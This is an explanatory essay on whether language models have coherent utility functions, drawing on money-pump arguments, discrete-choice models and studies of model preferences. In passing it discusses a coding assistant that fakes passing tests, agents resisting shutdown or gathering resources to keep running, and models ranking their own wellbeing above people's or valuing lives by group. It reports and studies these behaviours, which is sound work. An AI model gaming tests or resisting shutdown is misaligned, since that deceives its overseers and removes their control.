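John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, they can agree that each will sometimes waive his veto, with the chances set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If this changes the result in one case out of ten, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by making such a commitment or by modifying itself.

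They acknowledge several weak points. For instance, John and David must hold the same beliefs about which offers will come, and must be far-sighted when they make the agreement but short-sighted when they trade, although a designer or a training process could supply the foresight. The example also depends on the veto rule. An agent that planned all its responses in advance could accept the same changes of topping without forming a preference between anchovy and the other two.

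The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it to the end. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. Such an agent would look like a utility maximiser within any one game, but a utility function fitted to that game might not predict its choices in the next.

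The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI that does not resist shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between running for a short time and running for a long time would not give anything up to change which one happens, even if one became slightly more attractive. If training or self-modification tends to complete an agent's preferences, this safeguard may not last.

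### Would training remove exploitable preferences?

The usual argument for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AI capable, keep the systems that perform best, and use those systems to improve the next ones. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this process should remove them. Bales agrees that the process will probably make AI less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference.

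Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Two of three directors may prefer plan X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or voting has other benefits. An exploiter would have to know about the cycle, want to use it, and control the options involved. Cheating someone with false information is often easier, and satisfying the expected utility axioms gives no protection against that.

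Removing exploitable preferences also takes effort that could go into making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Exact expected-utility maximisation requires an impractical amount of computation unless the agent describes the world coarsely. Even an AI that trains its own successor might have reason to leave a cycle in place. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lose one of these preferences. If it came to prefer A to C, it would pay to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a worse result.

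Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But if an AI is much more capable than people, they may be unable to find its remaining inconsistencies, so it will look coherent to them. This is plausible for an AI far beyond human ability, but it gives little guidance about systems whose inconsistencies people can still find.

Bales arrives at a weaker version of the second premise. Exploitation arguments suggest that AI will come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often encounters and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace likewise argues that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. For a trained policy, this pressure should be strongest in situations that resemble training. If no training task exposes a cycle, the policy loses no reward because of it, so training puts no direct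 pressure on the policy to remove it. These arguments therefore give less support to predictions out of distribution, where a utility function would be most useful.

### The law-abiding trader

An agent that cares about its actions as well as their results may accept what looks like a loss to someone who counts only results. Suppose a firm has a trading program that maximises profit, whether or not its trades are legal. The firm builds a second program with the following utility function:

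- If the profit-maximiser would act legally in the current situation, copying its action has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0.
- If the profit-maximiser would break the law, making no trade has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0.

The second program buys undervalued shares when the profit-maximiser would, but does nothing when the profit-maximiser would trade on inside information. It gets a utility of 1 at every step, the most it could get, so it maximises expected utility. It loses nothing by its own utility function when it gives up illegal profits, though an observer who counted only money would see waste. A money-pump argument therefore gives it no reason to abandon the rule.

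This function resembles the trivial one that assigns 1 to whatever a policy does, but the law and the profit-maximiser determine its values in advance, so it can be used to predict what the second program will do in a new market. If the values could be chosen afterwards, an observer could explain away any money pump by redescribing the options, for example by counting pineapple pizza at noon and at one o'clock as different outcomes. Anyone who uses an exploitation argument to predict behaviour must first specify whether the agent cares about toppings, times, actions or whole sequences of trades.

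Whether a trained system gives weight to legality depends on its training. *Absolutist AI* (2023) objects that exploitation arguments assume developers reward only outcomes, when they can also penalise forbidden actions. Rewarding outcomes is often easier, though. A trading firm knows its profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

### Form and content

A single utility function can represent preferences that satisfy all four axioms. Incomplete preferences may require several utility functions, and preferences that violate continuity may require a list of numbers that the system compares in order, such as legality first and profit second.

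Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity. A trader that puts legality strictly first would pay one cent to avoid a 10 percent risk of breaking the law, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may seem excessive, but it is not a sure loss, because the payment reduces a risk the trader wants to avoid. Exploitation arguments therefore cannot show whether a rule such as "obey the law" works as a large feature weight, which a big enough profit could outweigh, or as an absolute constraint.

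Exploitation arguments give even less information about what an agent values. A coding assistant that gives honesty a weight of 2 and passing tests a weight of 1 is no more exploitable than one with the weights reversed, but the first usually admits its failures and the second usually fakes its results. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the theorems do not settle what an agent should value. According to Bales, we can get predictions only by narrowing down the possible utility functions with other evidence, such as studies of how current training methods shape AI systems. A chess program that values every game won, anywhere and at any time, has reason to gather resources and keep itself running, while one that values only making good moves in the current game has much less reason to do so. Bales suggests that once we know this much about a system's goals, we may learn more from that knowledge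 than from the expected-utility model.

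## What must hold for a weighted sum of features to describe a policy?

Even an agent that satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need not value anything as simple as a weighted sum of features. To describe the coding assistant with one weight on passing tests and another on honesty, an observer has to make six further assumptions:

1. The list of features includes everything that affects the choice.
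2. The features' contributions add, so that none depends on the level of another.
3. The weights stay the same across contexts and wordings.
4. The noise has the form that the model assumes.
5. Adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others.
6. The observer can separate what the policy favours from what it believes.

### Missing features

Suppose every honest report an observer has seen from the assistant was also short. A model with a weight on honesty and none on length will fit these sessions, even if the assistant chooses replies only for their shortness. In that case, the model will wrongly predict that the assistant prefers a long, honest report to a short, dishonest one. More sessions of the same kind won't reveal the error. The observer has to think of length as a possible feature and see choices in which honesty and length vary separately.

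### When contributions add

The main condition for adding the features' contributions is preferential independence. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines a group of features as preferentially independent if the ranking of options that differ only in those features doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, an assistant that prefers honest reports to dishonest ones when the tests pass must also prefer them when the tests fail.

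The economist Gerard Debreu proved the best-known theorem on this in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that at least three features affect them, and that every group of features is preferentially independent. Then a sum with one term per feature represents the preferences:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

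A sum in which each feature's term can be a curve is more general than a weighted sum. A curve can represent, for example, an assistant that cares more about fixing the first failing test than the tenth. For yes-or-no features the two sums are equivalent, because a term with only two values works like a weight.

A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 reduces the number of groups of features an observer has to check. According to Keeney, Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent, so are their union, their intersection and the parts they don't share. With passing, honesty and brevity as the features, an observer can test "passing and honesty" together and "honesty and brevity" together, and infer the rest. Keeney and Howard Raiffa applied results of this kind to practical decisions in a 1976 book.

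Debreu's theorem requires features that vary finely, but many features of AI behaviour have only two or three levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, show that preferential independence does not guarantee that a sum fits the agent's preferences in such cases. In their example, one feature has levels a, b and c, the other has levels d, e and f, and the agent ranks all nine combinations. The ranking satisfies preferential independence, but it puts af above cd, ce above bf, and bd above ae. No sum can fit this ranking, because it would have to give the three preferred options a higher total score than the three rejected ones, and both groups contain the same six levels, so their totals are equal. An observer can check whether any sum fits a given set of choices by using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities.

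When choices are noisy, the rate at which the assistant chooses each option provides a stricter test of whether contributions add than its ranking does. A ranking cannot be used to distinguish a sum from a product, because taking exponentials turns a sum into a product without changing the order. In the running example, repairing the bug has a utility of 3, reporting failure 2, faking a test 1, and falsely claiming that failing tests pass 0. The first two options differ only in whether the tests pass, and so do the last two. Both gaps are 1, so the assistant should choose the passing option 73 percent of the time in each pair. If it chose the repair over the report 73 percent of the time but the faked test over the false claim only 55 percent of the time, the contributions would not add, although the ranking would be the same.

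*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) gives a similar condition for utilities that come from lotteries: the agent must be indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. In one such pair, the first gamble is an even chance of a repair or a false claim, and the second is an even chance of a fake or an honest failure. In both gambles the tests pass half the time and the report is honest half the time, so a sum gives both an expected utility of 1.5. An agent that especially wanted to avoid failing the tests and reporting dishonestly at once would prefer the second gamble.

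### Accuracy that matters only for benign requests

Suppose developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers to benign requests, but its training gives it no reason to favour accuracy when someone asks how to poison a neighbour. It gives the accurate one of two candidate answers 88 percent of the time when the request is benign and 50 percent of the time when it is harmful. An observer tries to fit this with separate weights on "accurate" and "benign request":

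U = w₁ × accurate + w₂ × benign

This cannot work. Both candidate answers respond to the same request, so the second term is the same for each and cancels out of the comparison. The utility gap between them is w₁ whatever the request. If benign and harmful requests are equally common, the best-fitting value is 0.80, which predicts an accurate answer 69 percent of the time in both cases. The observer needs an interaction term, a weight on the product of the two features:

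U = w₁ × accurate + w₂ × benign + w₃ × accurate × benign

| Request | Actual rate of accurate answers | Best fit with separate weights | Fit with w₁ = 0 and w₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| Harmful | 50% | 69% | 50% |

More data would not help the model with separate weights. If the observer saw mostly benign requests, the model would fit those well and predict that the policy would give poisoners accurate help.

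Such failures are common in human preferences too. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no fixed weight on red wine describes them. They also report the common reply that such failures nearly always come from badly chosen attributes. The observer of the chatbot could define a single feature, "gives accurate help with a benign request", and return to a plain sum, but this feature is the same interaction under a new name. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights, or 55 if every pair of features can interact, or 1,023 if every combination can. Like any other features, the interactions need to be few and chosen in advance.

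### Beliefs that look like preferences

An assistant chooses by what it expects an action to lead to, so different combinations of beliefs and weights can produce the same choices. Suppose one assistant has the usual weights of 1 on passing and 2 on honesty, so faking has a utility of 1 and reporting honestly has a utility of 2. Another puts a weight of 1 on passing and none on honesty, but loses 4 units of utility if someone catches it faking, which it believes will happen half the time. For the second assistant, faking has an expected utility of 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 and reporting honestly has a utility of 0. Honest reporting is better by 1 for both assistants, so under a logistic choice rule both report honestly 73 percent of the time.

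If both assistants then learn that nobody will check the tests, the one that values honesty still reports honestly 73 percent of the time. For the other, faking now has a utility of 1, so it reports honestly only 27 percent of the time. An observer can tell them apart by stating the relevant probabilities in the prompt and varying the chance of detection, provided that the assistants take the stated probabilities at face value.

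### Red buses and blue buses

The Bradley–Terry rule covers two options. The logit model extends it to any number:

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / Σ exp(U(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b

The ratio P(a)/P(b) is exp(U(a) − U(b)), which doesn't depend on any other option. Adding a third option therefore leaves the relative odds of a and b unchanged. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from both preferential independence and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

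Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the standard counterexample. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. If colour doesn't matter, the commuter should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But in the logit model the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay even, and the odds between the two buses are also even, so the model predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time and take each bus a third of the time.

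Duplicates cause the same problem for the coding assistant. Suppose it gets a second way to fake the test that differs from the first only in a variable name. The logit model predicts that its rate of honest reporting will fall from 73 percent to e² / (e² + 2e), or 58 percent. Anyone who applies the logit model to whole replies has this problem, because a language model can word the same report in thousands of ways. The observer has to decide which wordings count as one option.

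The error comes from the logit model's assumption that each option's random noise is independent, which gives a second bus a second chance to beat the car. But whatever makes the bus attractive on a given day, such as rain, applies to both buses. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called independence of irrelevant alternatives quite unrealistic in many situations and proposed a model with correlated noise. If the two buses always receive the same noise, the car is still chosen half the time and the buses split the rest.

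Correlated noise cannot explain every effect of adding an option. In the attraction effect, which psychologists have observed, adding an option that is clearly worse than x makes people choose x more often. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that random utility models rule this out. If the utilities and the noise stay the same, a new option can reduce how often the existing options are chosen, but it cannot increase it for any of them.

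*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on classification questions, such as sorting bank customers' queries by topic. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the existing ones. A near-copy of an existing option changed the top choice in 15 percent of the banking questions, while other additions changed it in 5 or 6 percent. An option that resembled a wrong answer took probability from that answer, as the red bus does from the blue bus. The researchers rejected the attraction effect as an explanation. Because these questions have correct answers, the experiment measured how Jev classifies text, not what it favours, but the same problem could affect any experiment in which an AI chooses from a list.

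### Sampling a token is a random utility model

A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary and then samples one token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this step is exactly a random utility model. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the standard sampling rule is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

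Raising the temperature τ makes the output more random. Buchanan and Foster show that adding noise τεᵢ to each logit and picking the largest total gives the same probabilities, if each εᵢ is drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution.

To prove this, let t = exp(−εᵢ) for a given draw εᵢ. Token i beats token j with probability exp(−t × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). The draws are independent, so the probability that i beats every other token is the product of these probabilities. Averaging over εᵢ means multiplying this product by e⁻ᵗ, the probability density of t, and integrating from zero to infinity. The integrand becomes e⁻ᴷᵗ, where K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all tokens, including i itself. The integral is 1/K, which is the sampling rule.

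Economists have long used this equivalence for people, but they have to estimate utilities from choices and assume a form for the noise. Researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly, and the sampling rule determines the form of the noise.

The result holds for any logits, so it does not show that they are stable preferences. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a higher logit than "Rome", but this reflects knowledge of geography rather than a preference for Paris. The theorem also treats each prompt separately. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds automatically within one prompt, but offering another option changes the prompt, and the network then computes new logits that may be unrelated to the old ones. Without further restrictions, the logits are again the trivial utility function.

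Buchanan and Foster therefore add an assumption, which can fail, that the logit of an answer equals κV plus a constant for that prompt. Here V is the utility of the option the answer stands for, and κ is a scale that stays the same across prompts. A change in κ can look like a change in values. If someone doubled the temperature in the coding example, honest reporting would drop from 73 to 62 percent. An observer who didn't know about the temperature change would conclude that both weights had halved, though honesty would still weigh twice as much as passing.

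### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios to find out whether the logits behave like stable utilities. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of portfolios A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter. Because the prompt stated both figures, Buchanan and Foster had less need to guess what the model believed about the portfolios. They read the logits of the two letters for the open-weight models. For most tests of the proprietary models, they asked the same question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

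| Test | What a model must do to score 1 | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the letters offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give A and B equal probability when they are the same portfolio | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
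| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between A and B when a portfolio worse than both joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, and the other eleven scored at least 0.957. However, these scores are based on choices that Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of each pair, which removes any constant advantage of the letter A or of the first position. The answer to a single question still includes any such advantage.

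The advantage can be very large. When A and B were the same portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B split its probability about 58 to 42, while Qwen 3 14B put more than 99.9 percent on one letter. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but position also changed some choices between different portfolios. Across the open-weight models, it never decided the choice in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14 percent of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of those in which the two portfolios had about equal utility. The weighted sum is therefore missing a feature for position, which matters most when preferences are weakest.

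Independence of irrelevant alternatives failed more widely. Gemma 4 31B scored lowest, at 0.12, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.92, which means they changed by about 17 percent. A factor of 15 does not reverse a preference that started at 1,000 to 1 but can reverse one that started at 3 to 1. This is why the models could rank portfolios almost perfectly while the strength of their preferences shifted.

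The scores also exaggerate the differences between models, because they depend on the size of the logit gaps. Gemma 4 has the largest κ of the twelve models, nearly 40 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the smallest. The same proportional change in a utility gap therefore changes Gemma's odds much more than Llama's. The score also varied with κ among some fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.95 with a κ of 1 to 0.50 with a κ of 4.

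### How much risk aversion, and how stable?

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function with two features:

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference can change decisions, such as the choice between a cautious portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and a bold one with 12 and 30 percent.

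| Model | Utility of the cautious portfolio | Utility of the bold portfolio | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.6 | 8.8 | Bold, 66% of the time |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2.7 | 0.1 | Cautious, 56% of the time |

For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in logit gaps on the main set of pairs, but only 48 to 71 percent on random pairs. Buchanan and Foster chose the main pairs to separate the effects of return and risk. Such pairs tend to differ widely in both, which makes anything else that affects the logits look small by comparison. The estimates of β hardly changed between the two sets, so the trade-off between return and risk was stable. The unexplained variation could come from interactions, curved contributions or features that the formula omits.

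Wording had a larger effect. When Buchanan and Foster replaced full sentences with a compact list of the same figures, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and it was no longer the most risk-averse of the open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which makes it almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral also have the smallest values of κ, so return and risk hardly moved their logits, and a small shift could greatly change the ratio between the two effects. A fitted weight is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from a model with strong preferences and changes little when the prompt is reworded.

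### One token and a model that reasons first

A single forced token shows which option a model favours when it answers immediately. This helps predict the behaviour of systems that use models that way, such as a program that asks for a one-letter classification. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the logits of the final letter then depend on that reasoning.

Suppose a model's reasoning ends in favour of portfolio A in half of its runs and portfolio B in the other half, and each time its logits then favour that portfolio by 4. In a single run, the model would give one portfolio a 98 percent probability at the final token, but over many runs it would choose each portfolio half the time. The theorem about sampling still applies to the final token, but the policy as a whole is a mixture of random utility models, one for each line of reasoning, and a single set of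 utilities may not describe it.

Buchanan and Foster had four of the open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. The scale κ rose in all four, so return and risk had more influence on the final token, but the effect of position grew faster than κ. In Qwen 3 8B, the position effect also changed direction. Risk aversion fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. The weights that describe a model's immediate answers may therefore be wrong for the same model when it reasons first.

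## Do the choices language models state fit a single utility function?

The choices language models state largely fit a single utility function when the questions share one format, and one ranking can predict more than 90 percent of a large model's answers. When the task or the wording changes, the broad order of the ranking usually holds, but the distances between outcomes and the order of closely ranked outcomes often change.

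### Five hundred outcomes

The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's experiments differed only in return and risk. Mazeika and colleagues set a harder test in *Utility Engineering*, released in February 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year. They used 500 outcomes that had little in common, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike.

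Each question described two outcomes as observations about the world, and the model had to give the letter of the one it preferred. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and used the share of answers favouring an outcome as the strength of the preference. To save money, they asked about only 8,965 pairs. After each round they refitted the Thurstonian model and chose new pairs mainly from outcomes with similar mean utilities and few comparisons so far. They then tested the fit on randomly chosen held-out pairs, and compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a program that answered at random.

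| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin-tossing program |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out choices that the utilities predicted | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The program's first figure is above 50 percent because 20 tosses rarely split exactly ten and ten. Across the 23 models, the fit was better for those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 percent in the largest models. Newer models fit at least as well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944 for seven of them.

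These results rule out random answering, but 92 percent is less demanding than it sounds because most random pairs from such a varied list are easy. A ranking of 500 outcomes would predict 92 percent of choices even if it were always right about outcomes more than 42 places apart and no better than a coin toss about closer ones. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right about similar outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another.

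### Lotteries, means and ends

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to check whether the fitted utilities also measure how much more a model prefers one outcome to another. In models with higher MMLU scores, a lottery's fitted utility tended to be closer to the average utility of its prizes (the correlation between score and error was −0.87). The trend also held, but was weaker, when the model had to judge the chances itself, as with the outcome of a future election. The fitted scale therefore comes closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's in more capable models, but a trend in average error doesn't show that any model satisfies their axioms.

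Another test checked whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves. Suppose hard work leads to promotion 70 percent of the time and to burnout otherwise. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit was worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So the utilities of starting states reflect where those states usually lead. But a model that had merely learned that people speak well of hard work could pass the test without working out any consequences.

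The linear probes described earlier predicted utilities from the model's internal activity as it read a single outcome, with no alternative to compare. They did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B but much better in Llama 3.3 70B. A large model's representation of "you receive a kayak" therefore already contains information about how the model will rank the kayak against other outcomes.

Choices about time were also orderly, but the pattern can lead to inconsistent plans. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices much better than an exponential one. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward's value by 1 + kn after a delay of n months. If k is 0.2, $1,100 next month is worth $917 today, so the discounter takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,100 is worth $306 and the $1,000 is worth $294, so it plans to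 wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it switches to the $1,000, a reversal that an exponential discounter never makes.

### Indifference and forced answers

Averaging over both orders conceals a strong habit of picking the same letter regardless of which option it labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar habit but favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way to express indifference when the format has no option for it, which averaging counts as an even split. In support, they found that averaging improved the utilities' predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models.

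This fits the portfolio experiments, where position mattered most when two options had similar utilities. But a preferential gap would produce much the same results, and three widely spaced sums are too few to tell whether slightly more than $3,000 would have changed the choice.

Forced choice may also create preferences that a model would not otherwise state. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two additional answers, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked for their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Forced rankings still carry some information, since a model with no leanings would have scored like the coin-tossing program. A forced answer can reveal a leaning that a model wouldn't otherwise state, but it gives no reason to expect that leaning to affect the model's behaviour when the model is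 free to decline.

In one small experiment, an independent researcher had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between twelve tasks, which ranged from writing a poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants and included "do nothing". The models could refuse to choose in one version but had to name an option in the other. The researcher fitted Bradley–Terry ratings with "do nothing" set to zero. For each model, the same tasks were rated above and below "do nothing" in both versions, but the strength of the ratings sometimes differed substantially. Both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so forcing a choice produced a ranking of those tasks that was mostly absent from the free replies.

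The researcher also offered pairs of tasks to do one after the other. A pair's rating roughly followed the sum of its two tasks' ratings, except that Haiku rated "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. Adding fixed ratings can't produce this, because two tasks that are each better than nothing would also have to be better than nothing together.

### Exchange rates between lives

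The study's most controversial result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are fitted constants. An exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose utility equals that of one person from another. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rates were about ten American lives for one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may answer that it has no such preferences.

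In this formula, if two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a). If b_X − b_Y is 0.5, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when the slope is 1, but 12 to 1 when the slope is 0.2. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from strong favouritism, or from slight favouritism in a model that responds weakly to the number of people.

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, objected to reading these rates as a willingness to sacrifice lives. The questions asked the model to compare two pieces of good news, not to trade some lives for others, and Mazeika has said in online discussion that the options were not designed to exclude each other. Good news can also imply bad news. If doctors save an American from malaria, an American has caught malaria, which is rare and might signal an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing American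 lives less. A critic who reran the experiment reported that the gaps between countries shrank dramatically when the prompt stated that only one of the outcomes would happen.

Mazeika replied that the experiment concerned terminal illness, which is common everywhere, and that the exchange rates hardly changed when the prompt specified people "who would otherwise die". This answers the malaria example better than the rerun, in which a change of wording made a large difference. In the same discussion, Mazeika reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. On this view, the value a model assigns to an outcome depends on how much it reasons first. The NeurIPS version of the study does not include the result on reasoning.

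The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, used a similar method on newer models. Most still valued lives from different groups very unequally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one South Asian life as much as 18 white lives, and GPT-5 valued racial groups almost equally except for white people, whom it valued at a twentieth of the others. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

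A comparison of immigrant groups casts doubt on what such numbers measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two labels describe essentially the same people. Its answers must therefore depend partly on the connotations of the words, not only on who would be saved, and the same may be true of its answers about the other groups.

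### From rewording to a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their utilities depended on wording. They translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased the instruction, renamed the options and placed the questions after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from all these versions correlated strongly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that value profiles were also stable when the language of a questionnaire changed, with correlations of at least 0.954. Prompt wording moderately affected how models rated their own values but had little effect on how they chose between actions in a described situation.

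None of these checks changed the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and had them choose between outcomes as part of that task. A fifth version of the prompt contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events, AI capabilities and the model's own future. Each model compared every pair of outcomes in every version.

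The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between versions, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two versions. Both can be true because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so the overall order stays largely the same when neighbouring outcomes swap places. Some changes mattered for safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none when it was anything else.

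Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities when "no change" has a utility of zero. For the median pair, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this spread must be noise, since five estimates would differ even if the true rate stayed the same. The changes in rank are stronger evidence, because the researchers tested them against resampled data.

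In a companion experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy and culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the results in 37 percent of comparisons between versions. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent of tests, and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent. Robustness to paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a new task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. Capable models may be more consistent within one setting but vary more between settings. We would not expect this from a fixed utility function, but it would make sense if capable models are better at judging what suits a news article or a video script. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

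The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by models' short decisions about everyday dilemmas with those in their longer arguments about the same dilemmas. The two correlated only weakly, and the strength of the correlation depended on how many arguments the model had to give.

### Fairness in allocation games

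Economists have long used games to measure how much people care about others, and Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, applied them to open-weight models. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Most models split it about evenly. Cook and colleagues explained this with a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced:

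U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The weight α measures dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures dislike of having more. A player who gives away g out of $100, and keeps at least half, has a utility of (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g). Each extra dollar given changes this by 2β − 1, so the player gives $50 if β is above one half and nothing if it is below. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than experiments typically find in people.

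The aversion weakened when Cook and colleagues removed the social context and presented the division as a currency exchange. The models then kept more for themselves. Telling the models to adopt a persona had less effect. The currency exchange had the same payoffs as the original game, so a weight fitted to the original would predict too much sharing in the exchange.

The weight may not have changed. A model that treats the task as a currency exchange may not account for the fact that its choice leaves someone else worse off. It may also recognise the dictator game and recall how people play it, and the models' written reasoning sometimes referred to the economics literature. Either way, predicting behaviour from the fitted weight requires knowing how the model will interpret the situation. In a job-search game, where a model accepted or rejected a series of offers, its choices were harder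 to fit with any stable preference.

### Retraining a model to match a citizens' assembly

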